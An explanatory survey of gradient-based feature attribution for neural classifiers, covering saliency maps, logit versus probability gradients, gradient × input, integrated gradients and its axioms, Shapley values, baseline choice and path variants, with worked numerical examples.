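*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a classifier's decision about a single example by the gradient of the class probability at that example. The paper called this gradient an explanation vector. Most earlier methods ranked features for a whole dataset, so they could not show that a feature matters for some examples but not others.

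"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" mainly tested the method on a chemistry problem, using a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that is not a neural network, to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. On 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic tended to have positive derivatives. The tenth was very rare in the data. All five known detoxifying substructures tended to have negative derivatives. Epoxides, a toxic group, raised the predicted probability in most compounds, but in steroids their derivative was slightly below zero, an exception that an average over the dataset would have hidden. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

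This is good evidence that the gradient can recover what a model has learned, but the setting was favourable because each feature had its own meaning and chemists knew what the sign of its effect should be. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody knows in advance whether brightening it should make a picture look more like a dog.

### The algorithm

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep image classifier. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in 1,000 classes. Their procedure needs one backward pass:

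1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Start the backward pass at that class's logit and continue it to the pixels. This gives three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three values for each pixel, and display the results as an image.

Steps 3 and 4 discard information. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for its three colours, and its neighbour has 0.3 for each. The map shows 0.7 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second. Yet brightening all three colours equally lowers the logit by 0.4 per unit at the first pixel and raises it by 0.9 at the second. The map therefore gives the larger value to the pixel with the smaller effect, and doesn't show that this effect is negative. Raw maps also tend to look noisy. Simonyan and colleagues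 averaged ten maps for each photograph, computed from cropped and mirrored versions.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested saliency maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Pixels in the top 5 per cent of the map served as examples of the object's colours, and pixels in the bottom 30 per cent as examples of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm then extended the object to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and a box around the largest connected region gave the predicted location. This was done for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

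The saliency method was trained only on class labels and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. This was lower than the 50.0 per cent of the same group's fully supervised entry from the year before, but higher than the 29.9 per cent of the winner, which was trained on images with the objects' positions marked.

The result shows that the maps contain information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier relies on, because the competition compared the boxes with human annotations, not with the network's behaviour. If a network recognised cows by the grass around them, an accurate map of its sensitivities would highlight the grass and score badly in the competition.

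### From sensitivity to importance

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by comparison with a linear model. Their argument has three steps:

1. In a linear model, S(x) = w · x + b, the size of each weight measures the importance of its feature.
2. Near a given image, the network is approximately a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient.
3. Therefore the size of each entry of the gradient measures the importance of that pixel in that image.

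The comparison has a problem even with linear models, because a weight depends on the unit of its feature. The two-input network has an input gradient of (6, −4) at (1, 1). Suppose x₁ is a length in metres. If the network is adjusted to take x₁ in centimetres, the value of x₁ becomes 100 times as large and its derivative falls from 6 to 0.06. The predictions stay the same, but x₂, with a derivative of −4, now appears far more important than x₁.

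Baehrens and colleagues rescaled every feature using its mean and variance, which in effect makes one standard deviation the unit. This is sensible, but it makes the ranking of features depend on how much each one varies in the chosen dataset. Saliency maps mostly avoid this problem because all pixels share a scale, but it fully applies to inputs with different units, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

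Weights can also mislead when features vary together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are positive and always equal in the data. Then the two-input network's output is 3(2x₁ − x₁) − x₁ = 2x₁. The model x₁ + x₂ has the same output on these inputs, but its gradient is (1, 1) instead of (6, −4). The two models differ only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are unequal, which never occur in the data. A gradient therefore depends partly on how a model would respond to inputs unlike any in the data.

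For a network, unlike a linear model, the gradient approximates the output only for small changes to the input. Setting x₁ to zero in the two-input network, for example, is too large a change. The gradient can also be close to zero for a very important feature if the output is flat near the input (saturation). Baehrens and colleagues described an example with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability is at its peak and the gradient is zero, although the horizontal position completely determines the class. They suggested using the Hessian in such cases. It shows which direction matters, but doesn't give the feature's influence a positive or negative sign, because the probability falls on both sides.

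The conclusion is also hard to test because "importance" has no agreed definition. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), researchers generally consider a feature important if removing it makes the prediction fall sharply. The gradient may not predict that fall. Simonyan and colleagues offered another interpretation that needs no linear model, in which the largest derivatives mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This interpretation describes sensitivity and is correct for small changes.

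Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) show in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* how much sensitivity and importance can differ. They built images from two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a fixed pattern with no information about the class. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The input gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

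The gradient may still be correct here, because a network that must recognise digits in either position can be sensitive to changes in both, including small changes to the meaningless pattern. But a reader who used the map to locate the evidence for this particular prediction would be misled about half of the image.

### Which output to differentiate

The two founding papers differentiated different outputs. Baehrens and colleagues used the class probability, while Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. Two other options are the logarithm of the probability and the difference between two logits. If z₁, …, z_K are the logits and p₁, …, p_K the probabilities, the gradients for class c are:

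- logit: ∇z_c
- log-probability: ∇log p_c = ∇z_c − (p₁∇z₁ + … + p_K∇z_K)
- probability: ∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c
- difference from class k: ∇z_c − ∇z_k

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of that class's logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.80 for dog, 0.15 for cat and 0.05 for car. A small increase in feature A raises all three logits at a rate of 3, while feature B changes them at rates of 2, −1 and 0. The gradient of the dog log-probability is therefore 3 − 3 = 0 for feature A and 2 − 1.45 = 0.55 for feature B.

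| Output | Derivative for A | Derivative for B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 3 | 2 |
| Dog log-probability | 0 | 0.55 |
| Dog probability | 0 | 0.44 |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | 0 | 3 |
| Dog logit minus car logit | 0 | 2 |

A is the more important feature for the dog logit, but it has no effect on the other outputs, because it raises the rival logits by the same amount. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) uses this case to argue that explanations should generally start from the probability. Training and classification both depend on how the logits compare, which a single logit doesn't show.

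Simonyan and colleagues had chosen the logit for almost the opposite reason. In a related experiment, they changed an image step by step to maximise the output for a class. They wanted the image to show only that class, but a class's probability can also be increased by lowering the scores of other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less striking.

The practical argument for using the logit is that the log-probability's gradient becomes very small when the prediction is confident. That gradient equals (1 − p_c) times a weighted average of the differences ∇z_c − ∇z_i over the other classes, so it shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1. *GAUGE* (2026), which describes a method for classifying data from several sources, uses the predicted class's logit for this reason.

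This objection has less force for a single saliency map, because the factor 1 − p_c is the same for every pixel and disappears when the software rescales the map for display, unless the values are so small that rounding errors distort them. For the same reason, the probability and the log-probability give identical maps after rescaling. The factor matters more in comparisons of gradient sizes across images. The difference between two logits has no such factor and can be used to answer a more specific question, such as "why a dog and not a cat?". However, the user must choose the rival class, and the table shows that this choice changes the result.

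Researchers have not settled on which output to take the gradient of. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the scores of gradient-based methods varied considerably depending on whether the methods explained logits or probabilities. A saliency map is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which output it explains.

### Adding the same function to every logit

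Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned the example of feature A into a general objection. Take any differentiable function g of the input and add it to every logit, so that the new logits are zᵢ(x) + g(x). The new probability of class c is

exp(z_c + g) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ + g) = exp(g) exp(z_c) / (exp(g) Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)) = p_c

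Adding the same scalar function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the loss for any input. But it changes each logit's gradient from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. Two networks that give identical probabilities can therefore have completely different saliency maps when the maps are computed from the logits.

In the two-input network, let the output f be the logit of one class and 0 the logit of the other. Adding g(x) = −6x₁ + 4x₂ to both logits makes the gradient of the first logit at (1, 1) equal to (0, 0), so neither input appears to matter. Adding g(x) = 100x₂ instead makes the gradient (6, 96), so x₂ appears to matter most. The probability of the first class stays 0.88 in both cases.

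Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They set g to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the gradients and activations of such a layer. Before the change, the logit's heatmap for one photograph highlighted a football. Afterwards it highlighted the top left corner, as did the heatmaps for other photographs and classes. The heatmaps for the probability did not change.

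Differentiating an output that g cannot affect avoids this problem. Adding g to every logit does not change the differences between logits, the probabilities or the log-probabilities, so their gradients stay the same. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, applied this idea to class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. They wanted to train classifiers to ignore the background by penalising any heatmap values there. A network could satisfy a penalty on each class's heatmap separately by adding the same values to all of them, without relying on the background any less. They therefore penalised the differences between classes' heatmaps, which such a shift leaves unchanged.

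Srinivas and Fleuret show that even the gradient of the loss can change greatly when the loss itself barely changes. Adding a wave of height ε and frequency m to the loss changes its value by at most ε, but can change each derivative by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by as much as 10. This objection is weaker than the one about logits, because the original and altered models are only nearly the same.

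The objection to logits shows that we cannot recover a logit's gradient from the classifier's behaviour, but there is some reason to think that the logits of ordinary networks do not contain a large arbitrary g. In the last layer, each logit is usually the product of a weight vector wᵢ and the previous layer's activations h, plus a constant. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to wᵢ is (pᵢ − tᵢ)h, where tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pᵢ and the tᵢ each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and plain SGD never changes the average of the vectors wᵢ. With 1,000 classes and random starting weights, this average starts out small, and shrinking the weights during training, as many engineers do, reduces it further.

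The average logit of such a network hardly depends on the input, so the gradient of a single logit is close to the gradient of the difference between that logit and the average logit. g does not affect this difference. The argument does not apply to networks trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, or to networks that have been deliberately altered.

### Why the maps look like objects

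If a logit's gradient could be almost anything, it is puzzling that saliency maps so often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed an explanation based on a second interpretation of the logits. A classifier's softmax gives the probability of each class for a given image, p(y | x). But one can also treat exp(zᵢ(x)), divided by a constant Z, as the joint probability density of the image x and the class i. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, then

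∇ log p(x | y = i) = ∇zᵢ(x)

because Z does not depend on x. Under this interpretation, the logit's gradient shows how to change the image so that it becomes a more typical member of the class. Adding g to every logit changes which images the density treats as typical, but not the class probabilities for any image. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that saliency maps look structured because this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

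To test it, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and made the implicit density more or less realistic. For the first purpose they used score matching, which brings the gradient of a model's log-density closer to that of the data. It does not require knowing the data's density, because the objective equals, up to a constant, the average over real images of

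trace(∇² log p) + ½‖∇ log p‖²

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives. Making it negative tends to put real images near peaks of the density. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to each image and estimated the trace from the average change in the logit. They trained a second network to increase the trace up to a limit, and a third with only a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient.

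They then started from random inputs and followed each network's gradient to produce images with a high logit for a given class. They checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned each image to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
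| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern, looking clearest for score matching and the gradient penalty and noisiest for the reverse objective. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant with the image's average value. Accuracy fell least with the maps from score matching and the gradient penalty, and most with those from the reverse objective.

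These results show that changing the implicit density changes the maps, as the hypothesis predicts. They explain ordinary networks less convincingly, because the ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so it was not a good model of the data. The gradient penalty also produced the most recognisable images in this comparison without any score matching, which suggests that smoother logits may be the common cause. The score-matched network's lower accuracy was partly due to its settings. In a later search, one combination of settings reached 75.37 per cent accuracy, and the classifier recognised 85.64 per cent of its images.

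In a further test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to rank pixels for the ordinary network. The maps from the networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty worked better than the ordinary network's own. A map can therefore do well on this test by finding the object in the picture, even if the map comes from a different model. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that it is best to avoid logit gradients when interpreting a classifier.

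In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revised the explanation. They trained networks to be less sensitive to small changes in the input, then compared the networks' input gradients with the gradient of the data's log-density, which they estimated using a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). As the networks became more robust, the similarity between the two gradients rose to a peak, then fell along with accuracy.

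Srinivas and colleagues' explanation is that realistic images occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Moderately robust networks become insensitive to changes that leave this surface, while remaining sensitive to changes along it. The researchers proved that, for very small random changes, this pattern of sensitivity is equivalent to the gradient lying along the surface. They also argue that only the part of the image that carries information about the class matters, not the whole distribution of images.

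The example of two equal inputs works the same way, with the data lying on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The gradient (1, 1) lies along the diagonal, while most of the gradient (6, −4) points across it. The model x₁ + x₂ has the shortest gradient of all the linear models with the same outputs on the diagonal, so a penalty on gradient size would favour it.

The type of robustness also affects the map. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to increase the loss, usually with a limit on how much each pixel may change. To first order, changing every input by up to ε can change the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For the gradient (6, −4) and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1. Training against such changes therefore penalises this sum, which favours gradients with only a few non-zero entries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained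 Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, as the amount of data and the width grow and ε shrinks to zero. Their proof uses an objective that matches the one in adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

A sparse map is easier to read, but it can omit features that carry just as much information as those it shows. If x₂ were always 0.9 times x₁, either input alone would be enough to predict the output. The linear model with the smallest sum of absolute weights would use only x₁, and its saliency map would be blank at x₂.

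## Sensitivity and contribution: gradient × input and integrated gradients

A saliency map shows the gradient, which measures only how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. A pixel can account for much of the output and still appear dark on the map, because changing it slightly would leave the output unchanged. A feature's contribution is its share of the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features.

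### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, small changes in x don't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and so is the sensitivity to x. But compared with a baseline of x = 0, the output has risen by 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the rise, so its contribution is 1.

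Image classifiers saturate in a similar way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened a photograph from black to its normal appearance and recorded a classifier's output for the correct class. The output rose early, then quickly flattened. A saliency map uses the gradient at the full photograph, where the output is nearly flat.

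### Gradient × input

In a linear model w · x + b, feature i adds wᵢxᵢ to the output. Gradient × input applies the same idea to a network, with the derivative in place of the weight:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1), the two-input network has the gradient (6, −4). Both inputs are 1, so gradient × input is also (6, −4), and its entries sum to 2, the network's output. At (2, 1) the gradient is the same, but gradient × input is (12, −4), whose entries again sum to the output, 8.

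The sums match because the network has no biases, the constant terms that most networks add inside each layer. Without biases, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by a positive number t multiplies the output by t, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(x) · x = f(x), and the left side is the sum of the attributions.

A bias breaks this equality. If the ReLU in the example receives 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, the output at (1, 1) is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The gradient is still (6, −4), so the attributions still sum to 2. Gradient × input doesn't solve saturation either, since in the one-input network it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

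### Changing the unit and moving the zero point

Unlike the plain gradient, gradient × input does not depend on a feature's unit. In the earlier example, changing the unit of x₁ from metres to centimetres raises its value from 1 to 100 and lowers the gradient from 6 to 0.06, so the product is still 6.

Moving an input's zero point changes gradient × input but not the gradient. Suppose engineers add 10 to every recorded value of x₁ and adjust the network's bias to cancel the shift. The derivative is still 6, but x₁ is now 11, so its gradient × input is 66. Switching from Celsius to kelvin moves the zero point in this way.

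Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on images whose pixels ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If m is the shift, w the weights of a first-layer unit and b its bias, the new bias is b − w · m, and the unit computes

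w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

The two networks therefore differed only in these biases and made the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient × input produced different heatmaps because it always gives zero attribution to pixels with the value 0. These pixels are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second.

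Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same attributions in both cases, a requirement they call input invariance. The requirement seems reasonable for pixels, because the choice between the two encodings is arbitrary. It would be less reasonable for a feature with a meaningful zero, such as the number of cigarettes a patient smokes per day.

### Integrated gradients

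Gradient × input implicitly compares the input with an all-zero baseline and assumes the slope at the input stays the same all the way back to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG), which lets the user choose the baseline and averages the slope along the path from it to the input.

Let x′ be the baseline. The points on the straight line from x′ to x are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. As α increases, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

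df/dα = (x₁ − x₁′)·∂f/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − xₙ′)·∂f/∂xₙ

where the derivatives are those at the current point on the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). The right side has one term for each feature, and the integral of that term is the feature's attribution:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each feature's attribution is the change in the feature times the average derivative of f with respect to that feature along the line. The derivation also proves completeness, the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness still holds when f has kinks, provided the line crosses them only at isolated points.

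In the saturated example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The method also works for the two-input network with the bias of −0.5. Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the ReLU is off for the first half, where the gradient is (0, −1), and on for the second half, where it is (6, −4). The average gradient is (3, −2.5), and its components sum to the output, 0.5. Without the bias, the gradient is (6, −4) along the whole line, so IG with a zero baseline gives the same result as gradient × input.

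### Computing the integral

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × the sum of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m

For the saturated example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, if the software uses slope 0 at the kink. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the attributions sum to approximately f(x) − f(x′), and using more points if they don't. This check can miss errors in different features that cancel out.

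Using more points does not help if the line runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal everywhere on the line, so the function has no gradient at any point on it, and IG is undefined. Software would still return an answer, but the answer would depend on how the function is written. With the usual slope of 0 at the kink, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives the attributions (0, 1), while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0).

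Sundararajan and colleagues used IG to find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions even though their neighbours differed. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds had identical effects on the output. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because they could confirm the explanation by inspecting the network.

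### The axioms

It is hard to test an attribution method directly, because a strange result may be due to the method or to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed conditions, or axioms, that any good method should satisfy. Besides completeness, they are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
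- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero. (The original name is Sensitivity(b).)
- Implementation Invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g.
- Symmetry: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal attributions.

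The plain gradient violates the Sensitivity axiom in the saturated example. DeepLIFT and LRP, two methods that alter the backward pass, violate Implementation Invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms wherever it is defined.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that IG is unique, but both steps of their argument were wrong as stated. The argument concerns path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path, not necessarily a straight one, from the baseline to the input. The first step was that only path methods satisfy completeness, Dummy, Implementation Invariance and Linearity, and the second was that IG is the only path method that also satisfies Symmetry.

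The first step relied on an economics theorem about dividing a project's cost among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that in the economic setting extra demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can rise or fall as a feature increases, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths, but paths that do reverse satisfy the same four axioms.

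Such paths can give strange results. Take f = x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Suppose the path goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The sum is 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output. To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the function never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input. This leaves only monotone path methods and averages of them.

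The second step fails because the Symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noted that a method can use the straight path in those cases and other paths everywhere else.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired this step with another axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the baseline and model change to match. If every feature differs from its baseline value, the features can then be rescaled so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry now applies to every pair of features, so it rules out every path except the straight one along the diagonal. For example, it excludes the path through (1, 0), which gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to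 x₂ for the product x₁x₂.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that other sets of axioms single out IG. One set includes proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. They admit that this axiom makes more sense for dividing the proceeds of an investment than for explaining a model. The theorems are correct, but they justify using IG only if the axioms suit the question, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

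### Dividing credit between features

The Shapley value, from game theory, also satisfies all the listed axioms. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is set to its input value, taken over all possible orders of setting the features one at a time. Because it averages over many paths, it does not contradict the result that IG is the only single-path method that satisfies them.

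Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG and the Shapley value on f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so the derivative is (1, 0) and IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised. If x₁ is raised first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, and raising x₂ then increases it by 1. In the other order, raising x₁ produces the increase, so the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5).

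Both answers are defensible. At (1, 3) only x₁ limits the output, and x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing it, which favours (1, 0). But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which favours equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective".

The IG attribution also depends on which feature is smaller. It is (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.001) and (0, 0.999) at (1, 0.999), although the output is nearly the same at both points. The Shapley values stay close to (0.5, 0.5).

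The methods can differ even when one feature does not simply limit the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half the output, while IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it because x₁ appears 100 times in the product. For the two-input network without the bias, IG gives (6, −4) and the Shapley value gives (4.5, −2.5). The Shapley value includes the effect of raising x₂ while x₁ is zero, where the ReLU is off. IG's straight-line path never passes through those points.

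IG takes much less computation. With n features there are n! orders, and each requires n evaluations of the model. A 100 by 100 pixel image has n = 10,000, so exact computation is infeasible, and even a small sample of orders takes tens of thousands of evaluations.

### Choosing a baseline

The attributions can change completely with the baseline, even if the model and the input stay the same. The table shows IG for the two-input network, again without the bias, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 2:

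| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −6 | 4 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but each explains the output relative to a different baseline. The last row explains why the output is 2 lower than at (2, 2). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it specifies what the output is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends reporting the baseline and path with any attribution, and cites a proof that no method can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

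Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that conveys "a complete absence of signal". The second condition matters because an imperceptibly altered photograph can score zero for its class, and if it were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly explain the alteration. They suggest a black image for photographs and vectors of zeros for text. The zero vector corresponds to no word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

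With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels no credit, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. This is correct if black means that nothing is there, but not if the model uses colour to recognise a blackbird. In a photograph of a killer whale, Sturmfels and colleagues found that IG did not highlight the black parts of the animal. They describe a similar problem in medicine. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros IG would give it no credit for a patient's predicted risk.

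A fixed rule for choosing the baseline can easily go wrong, as the shifted MNIST images show. When Kindermans and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, IG produced different heatmaps for the two networks because zero meant black in one encoding and white in the other. Filling the baseline with the darkest pixel value in the data solved the problem. That rule failed when they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, because a uniform baseline no longer represented black. They also calculated a shift that made the heatmap for a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible, and IG showed the cat with either baseline.

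These results show a problem with the rules for choosing a baseline more than with IG's formula. If the researchers had also added the checkerboard or the cat-shaped shift to the baseline, the attributions would have stayed the same, because IG has affine scale invariance. But choosing the right baseline requires knowing which input represents absence, and for many kinds of data nobody does. A person would notice a cat in an explanation of a digit, but might not notice an equivalent error in an explanation of audio or text.

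Another difficulty is that the points between the baseline and the input may be unrealistic. A photograph at half brightness is still recognisable, but a set of medical measurements scaled by half may describe a patient who could not exist. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that even if both ends of the path are physically possible, the states between them may not be. The average state of a system, a common baseline, may also never occur. IG then depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

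### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced, replaces the single baseline with a distribution D, usually the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues write it as

EGᵢ(x) = the average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)), over x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

Each sample needs only one gradient, because the software draws a new baseline and a new position on the line every time. The attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baselines. Black pixels can now receive attribution, since most photographs have other colours in the same place. But the attributions converge more slowly than IG's. In Sturmfels and colleagues' tests with 500 samples, they were further from the required sum than IG's were.

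Averaging over baselines can hide large differences between their attributions. If D consists of the four baselines in the table, with equal probabilities, the expected gradients are (0.75, −1). The attribution of x₁ looks small, but it ranges from −6 to 6 across the individual baselines. Using real photographs as baselines also does not make the path realistic, because the points along it are mixtures of two photographs, which a camera would not normally record.

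*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead draws baselines from the path itself, and shows that this is equivalent to weighting the gradients along it. For uniform sampling, the weight is easy to find. A gradient at position α counts only if the sampled baseline lies before it, which has probability α. The result is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

This gives more weight to gradients near the input, where the intermediate points are more realistic, but it brings back part of the saturation problem. In the saturated example, the output changes only in the first half of the line, where the weights are small, so the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25. The attributions now sum to the output minus its average along the path.

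### Other paths

Other methods change the path from the baseline to the input. At each step, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the features with the smallest derivatives, to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. Blur IG starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes Geodesic IG, which takes the shortest path under a measure of distance derived from the model's gradients.

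Salek and Enguehard argue that their path preserves Symmetry, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* contains a similar proof. No single bent path preserves Symmetry for all functions, but these methods can use a suitable path for each one. They lose Linearity as a result, because the path for the sum of two models generally differs from the path for either one, so the two models' attributions no longer add up to the attributions for their sum.

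Spectral IG avoids that drawback by choosing a path from the image alone. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the singular value decomposition to the difference between the image and the baseline, one colour channel at a time. The path adds the components with large singular values first. In photographs, these tend to contain the overall shapes, while those with small values contain fine texture and noise. An overlap setting controls how much the components are added at the same time, and at its maximum the path becomes the straight line of ordinary IG.

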